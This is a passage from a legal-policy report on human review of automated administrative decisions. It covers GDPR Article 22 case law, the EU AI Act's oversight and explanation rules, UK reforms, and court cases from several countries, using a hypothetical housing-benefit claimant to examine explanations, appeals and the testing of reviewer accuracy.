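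Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The court found the effects significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision.

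The CJEU was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could escape Article 22 by describing its score as preparation. The borrower could not then demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. This matters for people like the unemployed Poles who did not know they had a profile.

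So it may not help an office to say that an official had the last word. The bank had the last word too.

### A caseworker who almost always agrees

Under SCHUFA, an influential score is not always a decision. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the result rested on a factual finding about what lenders did with low scores. Treating another office's score as a decision would therefore require evidence of how that score is used.

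A high agreement rate cannot prove that caseworkers "draw strongly" on a system's result, because that is a claim about what causes their decisions. Suppose Lind's caseworkers refuse 97 of every 100 claims that the system marks for refusal. That looks much like the evidence in SCHUFA, but careful caseworkers would agree with an accurate system just as often without drawing on its result.

The office could measure how much the system's result affects caseworkers' decisions by dividing such files at random and hiding the result in half of them. If caseworkers refuse 97% of claims when they see the result and 95% when they don't, the result makes little difference. If they refuse only 60% without it, the result accounts for about 37 refusals per 100 claims, and a court should readily call it decisive.

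The CJEU had no such experiment and did not ask for one. Read literally, "in almost all cases" could cover a careful office with an accurate system. That seems wrong, but the consequences would be mild, because the office would have to find a legal basis and offer safeguards, and its claimants would lose nothing. Treating a nominal review as a human decision is the more serious mistake, because it leaves people with neither safeguards nor a real reviewer.

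### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a statistical model in 2016 to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. The model used ten facts about each person, including age group, sex, health, care duties and career so far, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The AMS planned to require advisers to use it from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020.

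In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. The court found it sufficient that AMS guidelines gave advisers the final say and that the AMS had trained them not to accept the result without question. The authority had objected that advisers with less time for each interview might adopt the score routinely, but the court treated this as a separate question about whether the AMS would enforce its own rules.

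Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment two weeks after SCHUFA. It applied the same test, although in SCHUFA one company produced the score and another used it, while here one public body did both. It held that a possibly "purely formal" separation between the score and the adviser's decision could not keep the score outside Article 22. Training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what other factors advisers considered or how much those factors counted, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back to establish those facts.

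To tell a careful caseworker from one who follows the score, a court does better to examine the other evidence in the file and the weight it carries than to ask who signed.

The AMS won the second round. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports the lower court's reasons, given on 1 September 2025:

- Advisers interviewed every job seeker before assessing their prospects, and considered matters the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing.
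- They could see a detailed explanation of each classification, and ask a designated colleague to check one that looked implausible.
- They could correct the result, and had to if their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite the correction.
- The AMS monitored corrections so that it could step in if an adviser simply accepted everything.

These are good reasons to think that advisers could disagree with the score, but weaker evidence that they would have. Polish staff also had the final say and seldom used it. The Austrian arrangements were better, particularly in explaining each result, but compulsory use never began, so nobody could observe how advisers would have behaved after a year of it. The court found no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive. PPC Land reports that the court also rejected the authority's argument, which was based on expert reports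 about how readily people adopt algorithmic recommendations.

The stakes were also lower than in Poland. People with low prospects kept access to 90 to 95% of support measures and lost only some expensive specialised training.

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* says the AMS had already had to delete all the data and the project is definitively over, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the ruling supports the tool's continued use. The legal test still applies, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated it in June.

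### What the Dutch authority looks for in a reviewer

The Austrian courts had to work out for themselves what makes an official's part substantial. The Dutch data protection authority has tried to spell it out. It published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the four parts. Applied to Lind's claim, they would look roughly like this:

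| Part | What the guidance asks for | In Lind's office |
|---|---|---|
| People | Reviewers who consider all relevant facts, beyond those the system used, and understand AI well enough | The caseworker can take the dismissal letter into account and knows which register supplied the €1,900 |
| Technology | A clear screen that shows data in context and does not encourage automation bias | Both income figures appear with their dates, without a red mark |
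| Process | Review at the right moment, a manageable workload and real authority to override | The caseworker has time to phone her and can change the result before the letter goes out |
| Governance | Written policy, training and monitoring, including of override rates | Managers check approvals as well as overrides |

In the March draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other information matters. It gave the example of an algorithm that flags an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. Reviewers also need some idea of how the system reaches its results, because otherwise they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge its output. Where the work is too specialised for one person, the draft suggests a team that includes someone who understands the algorithm.

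Timing also matters, because someone who only checks a finished result may contribute less than someone who assembles the case with the system's help. By the time of a final check, the decision may in practice already have been made. The draft does not rule out a late check, provided it is thorough. To keep reviewers alert, it suggests also giving them files on people the system did not select, so that they don't assume something is wrong with every file they receive, which could have helped the Dutch childcare caseworkers.

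It looks doubtful that offices can generally organise meaningful review well when the algorithm follows fixed rules, although the draft assumes they can. The draft itself cites the Polish job centres as a warning. Organisations responding to the consultation concentrated instead on algorithms that rely on incomprehensible data and processes, which they said make meaningful intervention impossible, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

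The guidance sets no minimum review time or override rate, which is sensible but gives a claimant no clear threshold to cite. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also says in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that the guidance does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone "significantly".

Those questions are crucial when a system only selects people for a check. In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies may make such selections without specific legislation if a person then meaningfully assesses whether there should be consequences. Ministers later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the authority's conditions applied to selections outside the Article 22 ban. One condition is that significant effects begin only after the human review.

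The childcare benefits model would probably have failed that condition, because selection alone delayed new applicants' money. The authority accepted the manual check as enough in 2020, so its position is now stricter, or at least more exact about when the check must happen.

The tax authority (Belastingdienst) still had trouble meeting the condition in 2025. In August the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked it for a plan covering its selection tools. The tax authority's published response lists the regulator's concerns, including that meaningful human review did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had been unable to show that it did.

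### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its rules for high-risk systems to tools that advise an official as well as to those that make solely automated decisions, so an authority can't avoid the rules just by adding a signature. The rules cover AI that public authorities use to decide who may receive benefits or who must pay them back.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the supplier and the authority. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system performs. In Lind's office, the supplier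 would have to build a working override and the managers would have to let the caseworker use it.

Both articles mostly concern what reviewers are able to do. Neither requires reviewers to catch a given share of mistakes, and reviewers with every formal power often miss mistakes. Article 14 also does not generally require someone to examine each case.

The Act's scope has two relevant limits. First, its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That would probably exclude the Polish points system, Robodebt's averaging and Lind's benefit formula, but not the model that gave her a fraud score of 78. The GDPR has no such limit. Second, Article 6, as adopted in 2024, exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work. To qualify, a supplier could be tempted to stress how much the official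 decides. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not help the supplier of Lind's fraud model.

No benefits office has to comply with these oversight rules yet. They were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

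Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime and will continue to apply alongside the AI Act. In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) notes that the AI Act and the institutions' own data protection law provide for human intervention in different contexts. An authority that gives its caseworkers all the training and power that Article 26 of the AI Act requires could therefore still need a legal basis under data protection law if they let the score determine the outcome.

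### The United Kingdom's new rules

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it with four articles, 22A to 22D, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A caseworker's click made without considering the case should therefore not count as meaningful involvement, and British courts can reach that conclusion without relying on SCHUFA, which does not bind them.

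Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The old prohibition no longer applies to other significant decisions, and an authority may now automate them if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which have applied since 5 February 2026. It must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation that particular kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so a future government could narrow or widen the definition without a new Act.

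Full automation is now easier to justify, so an authority has less reason to disguise it. It still has some reason to, because the Article 22C safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. To rely on those safeguards, Lind would have to argue that her caseworker's involvement was not meaningful, and the office holds nearly all the evidence about that.

### A duty to ask whether the system works

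What does the law require of an official who really does take part? Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, finds an answer in a dispute about grammar schools. (He is not the Huq who defended machine decisions earlier in this report.)

In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools and drop a reorganisation that the government had approved. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with the reorganisation because he thought it had too little time to select pupils, especially since teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether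 the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

Samiul Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI. If a recommendation materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The inquiry required would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. This would give people some protection in cases Article 22C does not cover. A caseworker who treats Lind's score of 78 as a reason to refuse her would need some basis for believing that such scores are reliable.

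Samiul Huq's argument fits the old cases well. One that he cites, *Balajigari* (2019), was about migrants whom the Home Office suspected of dishonesty because the earnings they had declared to it did not match their tax records. The Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information. But those cases were not about AI, and Huq is proposing to extend them.

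Even if judges accept the duty, it will be hard to enforce. The authority has the main say in what inquiries to make. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because another inquiry would have been sensible. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational.

A court might well call it irrational for Lind's office to rely on a fraud model it had never tested, or to treat a mismatch with the tax register as proof when it knew the register ran months behind. If the office had tested the model two years ago, found it right in 80% of cases and kept using it, Lind would probably lose, however much a more recent test might have revealed. If a benefit formula leaves no discretion, she would do better to argue that the office got her income wrong.

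The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because what a rational authority needs to know depends on the circumstances. Huq may be right in principle, but in practice Lind would have to prove that a missing fact was central to a system she can't inspect.

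### Does a decision need a mental process?

Australian courts have faced the more basic question of whether there is a decision at all if nobody thought about it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax official entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter that the official did not read before it went out. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, and that this figure included the interest. The taxpayer paid on time. The tax office then demanded more interest and said the letter had been a mistake.

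Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to excuse him from paying the rest. The Full Federal Court disagreed by two to one, because a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt as authorities increasingly act through computers, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them.

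The majority's view helps an authority that wants to disown its own letter. It could also hurt someone who wants to challenge an automated notice, because Australia's main statute on judicial review covers "decisions", and the authority might reply that it never made one. Parliament has solved this problem in some fields. Social security law, for example, allows approved computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own. In fields without such a provision, an authority might still rely on *Pintarich* to argue that it made no decision.

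A nominal reviewer would easily pass the test, because it requires only that a person reached a conclusion, not that the conclusion was a good one. An aged care delegate who reads "level 3" and approves it has probably done enough, even though the law allowed no other level, and so has a caseworker who glances at "€0" and clicks. An Australian court could well treat that click as the decision, while a European court might find that the computer had already made it.

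## What explanation and appeal can an affected person demand?

Maria Lind still has to find out why the office refused her and get someone to correct the decision, whether or not a court counts the caseworker's click as human review.

### What a usable explanation contains

A usable explanation gives the facts the office relied on, the rule or weight it applied to them, and what would have changed the result. Here are two ways the office could explain its refusal to Lind:

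| | General description | Usable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | We compared your details with government records. | We used a monthly income of €1,900, which the tax register listed in December. You declared €1,200. |
| Rule | We applied the income rules for housing benefit. | The benefit is €400 minus half of any income above €1,000. On €1,900 that leaves nothing. |
| What would have changed the result | An official has reviewed your case. | You would have received something on any income below €1,800, and €300 on €1,200. |

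The statements in the middle column may all be true, but the office could send them to every claimant it refuses. If the same text would fit a claimant whose facts were different, it doesn't explain why the office refused this one.

Lind needs all three parts. She learns from the income figure that the office has a fact wrong. She or an adviser can use the rule to check the calculation. The last part shows how much she would gain from a correction. If the register had listed €1,250, correcting it would gain her only €25 a month, and she might reasonably decide not to contest it.

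Lind's fraud score of 78 is harder to explain because no rule produced it. The office can still change one fact, run the model again and see how the score changes, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. Suppose the score falls to 35 when the two income figures match. Lind then knows that a payslip should clear her. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

Explaining a decision by naming one deciding fact doesn't always work. The Dutch finance ministry thought that most of the parents its childcare model selected would have stayed in the top group if one characteristic had been different. A parent who asked which fact had led to the check could have been told, accurately but uselessly, that no single fact had. To explain the selection, the office would have had to change several facts together, and since many combinations would alter the score, it could have reported the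 least embarrassing one.

### The €10 phone contract

In a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the EU Court of Justice considered what people can demand. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her credit. When she asked how, the company told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed showed very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

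An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that a company owed a woman a better explanation of an automated decision. Vienna's city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already done enough. Another Austrian court asked the EU court what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing an algorithm is not enough, because few people could follow it. Telling her the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be a suitable explanation. This comes close to the right-hand column of Lind's table,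 although the court did not make such a comparison compulsory.

The words "actually applied" matter because an explanation can be clear, specific and false, and the customer had good reason to suspect hers was. One safeguard is to ask whether someone could work out the result from the explanation, as Lind could by hand.

The company had also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did. Confidential inspection is a reasonable way to check a formula, but it works poorly for facts about someone's life. A judge who saw €1,900 in a closed file would have no reason to doubt it, while Lind would spot the mistake immediately.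 The GDPR separately entitles people to see their own data.

The judgment concerned automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. An authority could therefore try to argue that it doesn't apply because a caseworker was involved, which would raise the dispute over SCHUFA and nominal review again.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, even if a caseworker was involved. When an authority or company bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies to the systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those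 for critical infrastructure.

Lind could probably use it only for her fraud score, because the €0 came from a fixed formula, and an authority might dispute even that. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis's 2026 comparison of how eleven jurisdictions would handle the same invented cases, concludes that welfare fraud algorithms fall outside the high-risk list because the list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. That reading is open to question, because the exclusion appears in the entry on credit scoring and not in the separate entry on public benefits.

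It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amending regulation kept this general date and postponed only some obligations and categories of system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the article is in Chapter IX of the Act, with the rules on monitoring systems already in use. This suggests that the right already applies.

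But the right applies only to high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed obligations include those for listed high-risk systems, so an authority could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before 2 December 2027. Claimants can try invoking Article 86 before then, but they would be unwise to count on it.

### AERIUS and the two Dutch routes to court

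Dutch judges developed a broader duty from ordinary administrative law. When granting permits, authorities used AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will deposit on protected nature areas. The program uses no machine learning. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms, and the Council of State gave its first AERIUS ruling on 17 May 2017.

The Council of State reasoned that a partly automated decision can become a black box for the people it affects, because they cannot check what the authority has done. This puts them at a disadvantage in court. The authority must therefore disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the result fully, in good time and on its own initiative. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the tax valuation of a home.

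"Choices" and "assumptions" cover more than a person's own data. In Lind's case they would include the two things that went wrong, the choice of the tax register and the assumption that its latest figure is her current income. The duty also begins earlier than the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act that depend on a request. Someone who doesn't know about a system is unlikely to make such a request.

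Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that the court that can enforce such a duty depends on what the person is challenging. Someone who disputes a single decision, such as a refusal of benefit, goes to the administrative courts, which can examine the general rule behind the decision only as part of that dispute. An authority's choice to use an algorithm does not count as a "decision" under the Dutch administrative law act, so anyone who wants to challenge the system itself must go to the civil courts. Class actions must also go to the civil courts.

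AERIUS came through the administrative courts. The leading civil case was about SyRI, a government system that combined data from many agencies to flag people as possible fraudsters. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague did not order the state to reveal the risk model, but without it the judges could not tell whether the intrusion into people's private lives was justified. They therefore held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which left the state without a legal basis for using the model.

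Because of this division, if Lind won in the administrative court, the office would have to reconsider its decision to refuse her but could keep using the outdated register for everyone else. To stop that, she would have to bring a second lawsuit in a different court, and would probably need an organisation to pay for it.

### Teachers' scores that nobody could check

The Houston school district in Texas used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' progress in tests with that of other pupils. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. SAS treated the software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the teachers and the district.

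The teachers' union sued, and a federal court issued its main ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* in May 2017. The US Constitution forbids a state to take away someone's property without due process, meaning fair procedures, and a secure job can count as property. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores and that a teacher could not reproduce one. The union's expert, who had much more access to the software than any teacher, could not reproduce them either.

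The judge let the claim about procedure go to trial because a teacher who cannot check a score cannot show that it contains a mistake. The union could therefore pursue that claim without first proving errors that secrecy prevented it from finding. The judge did not find that the scores were wrong. He accepted that using them was rational enough to satisfy the Constitution, and dismissed the claim that they were too unreliable to use at all.

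Correcting a mistake would have been difficult in any case, because each score depended on other teachers' results. The district warned that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and might alter everyone else's scores. Even a supervisor with authority to override a score would have had no practical way to work out the correct one.

The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The judge had suggested a similar solution that would let SAS keep its secrets but require the district to stop relying on the scores.

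Idaho used a program to calculate support for adults with developmental disabilities and refused to reveal the code, citing trade secrets. De Bellis reports that a federal court there found a breach of due process, required access to information about the assessment tool, and told the state to make sure that applicants had somebody to help them challenge the results. De Bellis thinks a due process claim would be weaker if an algorithm only flagged people, who then had a chance to send documents. That seems right if payments continue in the meantime, but new Dutch childcare applicants had to wait for their money.

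### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with little or no income. People apply online, and the social security agency automatically searches government databases for signs of income or other support and asks the applicant's bank how much money came in that month. It refuses anyone who received more than R624. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) draws lessons for AI from the grant, but searching for a name and comparing a sum with a fixed limit don't require machine learning.

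Two civil society groups challenged the rules. In January 2025, Judge Twala found both checks unreasonable and unconstitutional (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala, 2025). The databases were out of date, and the agency did not verify why an applicant's name appeared in them. The bank check treated every deposit as income, even if the applicant was holding the money for someone else or shared the account with relatives. Twala interpreted "income" as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments.

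An applicant could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but could submit only evidence that the agency had received with the application. The online form had no place for extra documents. For example, a woman who was refused because of a deposit meant for her sister's rent could not have known when she applied that she would need to explain it, and she could not add the explanation on appeal.

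The government conceded that this appeal was too narrow. Twala removed the ban on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation. He also doubted that a wider appeal alone would solve the problem, because very poor applicants would have to wait too long for it.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the appeal hearing in August 2026, the groups argued that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed. The 99% figure does not prove that the refusals were wrong, since many appeals would also fail if the system were accurate. But the figure isn't reassuring either, because a tribunal that can see only the original information will usually reach the original result.

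The government's lawyer replied that wrongly excluded people could appeal and have their information corrected, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. This defence is weak while the ban on new evidence remains. The lawyer also said that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because the system holds about 15 million people. Spending five minutes a month on each person would take 1.25 million hours, the work of more than 8,000 full-time staff. But officials could review only disputed refusals instead of every file. About 8.5 million people receive the grant, which leaves around 6.5 million who do not. If 5% of those asked for a review each month, about 180 officials could give each request five minutes. Real reviews would take longer and so need more staff.

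The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*) or by early December. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order being challenged, so the groups' victory has not yet forced the government to change the checks.

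### Can an appeal make up for a nominal first review?

An authority with a weak first check may argue, as South Africa's government did, that people can always appeal. This argument has some force, because if Lind could reach a careful reviewer within two weeks, she would suffer little harm from the caseworker signing without a real review. Whether an appeal is that good depends on what the reviewer can see and do, what happens to the money during the appeal, and who benefits if it succeeds.

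The reviewer needs the claimant's new evidence and the authority's own inputs. Dutch tax authorities must reconsider a disputed decision from the beginning, on the facts at the time of the review, so a payslip that arrives late still counts. Access to information about the system is less consistent. French law entitles people to the criteria behind an algorithmic decision, their weights and even the source code. But De Bellis expects the exceptions for investigating offences to block access to the code in fraud cases, so people facing the most serious accusations would see the least.

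The burden of proof can partly make up for a missing explanation. In one hypothetical case in the comparison, a tax authority demands payment with a fraud penalty and gives no reason except that an algorithm produced the demand. Courts in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands would annul it for lack of reasons, and German courts for lack of evidence. In Estonia the authority would have to prove that the decision was accurate. A benefit claimant is worse off. If an algorithm flagged an unemployed man and he could not prove that he was out of work, a German court would uphold the demand for repayment without examining whether the algorithm discriminated.

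The reviewer must also be free to depart from the algorithm. Australia's aged care reviewers apparently are not. Courts differ in what they can do with a wrong tax demand:

| Country | Review by the tax authority first? | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| France | Compulsory | Cancel or reduce the tax |
| Germany | Compulsory | Annul the demand and set the correct amount |
| Netherlands | Compulsory | Order a new decision by a deadline, with instructions |
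| United Kingdom | Compulsory step before suing | Quash the demand and declare what the authority's duties are |
| Austria | Not available | Make a new decision itself |

A court can end the dispute by setting the amount itself. If it sends the case back, the authority may run the same data through the same system, so the court needs to identify the faulty input in its instructions.

Waiting for an appeal harms people in different ways, so suspending the decision helps only some of them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. A Dutch objection does not normally suspend a decision, although a judge can order a temporary measure. In Germany an objection normally does, except for taxes and other public charges. Suspension would have helped Tom Reid, who could have kept his money while he looked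 for proof of when he left the warehouse. It would not help Lind, because suspending a refusal doesn't pay her rent. She would need a provisional payment, which the office might struggle to recover if she lost.

Finally, an appeal helps only those who bring one, unless the authority applies the result to everybody else. Suppose an office makes *W* wrong decisions, a share *a* of those people appeal, and the reviewer corrects a share *s* of their cases. The number of wrong decisions left is

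*W*(1 − *as*)

In the Dutch benefits system, about 4% of the selected applications led to an objection. At that rate, 20 of 500 people with wrong decisions would object, so a perfect reviewer of objections would correct only those 20 decisions. Appealing is burdensome, so an authority can't expect the other 480 people to come forward.

An agency may also lose individual cases and keep using the same method, as happened with Robodebt. Organisations can sometimes bring a wider challenge, as they did against SyRI and in South Africa, but many legal systems make this difficult. In the comparison's benefit fraud case, an association of unemployed people would probably have no right to take part in France, Germany, the United Kingdom or China. In Italy it could take part if it showed a collective interest of its own. In the Netherlands it would need legal personality, a stated purpose that covers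 the interest at stake, and real activities that serve that purpose.

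## What would make review work, and when should it be replaced?

Since most people never appeal, an authority can't rely on claimants to find its mistakes. It could equip its caseworkers to catch them, or have the whole system examined before anyone uses it. It could also remove the caseworker and automate openly, or stop using the system. These options suit different kinds of decision.

### A reviewer with something to check

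The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that a person sometimes has information the automated system lacks, such as the contents of Maria Lind's dismissal letter or what callers told the hotline workers in Allegheny County.

To act on such facts, the caseworker needs an override that takes no more effort than an approval. The office could ask for a short entry for either choice, naming the fact the caseworker checked, such as "payslip for April, €1,200". A caseworker who had checked nothing would find it harder to approve the refusal. At one minute each, the entries would add about 170 hours for 10,000 files. Staff may paste the same phrase into every file, however. The Polish ministry gave its job centres a list of ready-made justifications for overrides, and a similar list for approvals would make the entries worthless.

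Reasons for an individual result help only if the caseworker can check them. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose much less accurately when they received a wrong machine recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation such as "high risk because of income pattern" might mislead a caseworker in the same way. A caseworker who sees "€1,900, tax register, December" can compare the figure with a payslip.

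Ten minutes on each of 10,000 files would take about 1,670 hours, so an office will want to spend its time where mistakes are most likely. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should hand a file to a person when income records conflict with the declared income. If 800 files had such a conflict, half an hour on each would take 400 hours. But systems are often bad at detecting their own limits. If Lind had mistakenly entered €1,900 herself, there would have been no conflict to detect, so staff would still need to check some of the files that seem fine.

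The main objection is still that an office installs a computer because it does the job better than staff, then asks staff to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial automation, called this "an impossible task" in 1983. The objection is stronger against reviewing fraud predictions than against reviewing Lind's refusal, where the caseworker only has to compare an income figure with a payslip.

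### A test with known errors

An office can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by giving them test claims with known errors. Suppose Lind's office handles 10,000 claims in three months, and testers mix in 200 invented ones. Fifty contain an error, such as an outdated income, and 150 are correct. The software stops each test claim after the caseworker decides it, so no letter or payment goes out. Fifty extra errors among 10,000 claims barely change how often caseworkers see one, which matters because people who see errors all day probably look harder for them.

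If the caseworkers correct *x* of the *m* files with errors, their estimated catch rate is *d* = *x*/*m*, with an approximate 95% margin of

1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*)

If they correct 30 of the 50, the estimate is 60% and the margin is 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many files:

| Test files with errors | Margin around a catch rate of 60% |
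|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

The 150 correct files show how often caseworkers spoil a right result. Suppose they spoil none. The true rate may still be above zero, but if it were 2%, the chance of seeing none would be

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

so it is probably lower than that. When a system is wrong in 5% of cases, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the spoiling rate. Even the pessimistic figures of 46% and 2% give a ratio of 23, so this office could reasonably conclude that its reviewers do more good than harm. If they had spoiled six of the 150 files, or 4%, the ratio would be about 15, and the office's best guess would be that review was adding errors.

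These results are too imprecise to judge individual caseworkers. A caseworker who sees five of the faulty files and corrects three could have a true catch rate of anything from about 15% to 95%, so managers shouldn't use the test to rank staff. The average can also obscure a type of error that caseworkers usually miss. If half of the 50 errors were typing mistakes and half were outdated register entries, caseworkers might have corrected 23 of the typing mistakes and only 7 of the register errors.

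Testers can insert only the errors they recognise. If the officials behind Robodebt had written the test files, they would presumably have marked debts based on averaged income as correct. So someone outside the office, such as an ombudsman or a welfare lawyer, should choose some of the errors.

### Oversight by the institution

Green would make the institution the main safeguard, rather than the individual caseworker. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights, was poorly suited to the decision or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, even with a human reviewer. If staff were to decide with the algorithm's help, the agency would need evidence that their oversight works and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would then publish the justification, and could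 not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

The office could test Lind's fraud model by comparing caseworkers' decisions on the same past cases with and without it. If the model did not improve their decisions, Green's rule would bar the office from using it.

A check like this could have stopped Robodebt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that government departments already held data that contradicted the scheme's assumption of stable incomes. Officials could have tested the method on people whose fortnightly earnings they knew, and found false debts before sending any letters.

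In the article, Carney, the law professor whose tribunal rulings failed to stop Robodebt, imagines another flawed system and asks whether Australia's later reforms would stop it. For that to happen, people would have to discover that a computer was involved and get the decisions about them reviewed. Someone would then have to turn a successful review into action on the whole system, and the government would have to fix the fault. Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but have neglected harm to large groups and the deeper causes of that harm. He therefore argues for broader measures and discusses new regulatory bodies and more proactive oversight.

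Green relies heavily on approval before use, while Carney considers preventive measures at that stage problematic for mass decisions in human services. A check before launch could have caught averaging, but not a tax register that fell behind two years later. Approval should therefore expire after a set period, or as soon as the agency changes a data source or a weight.

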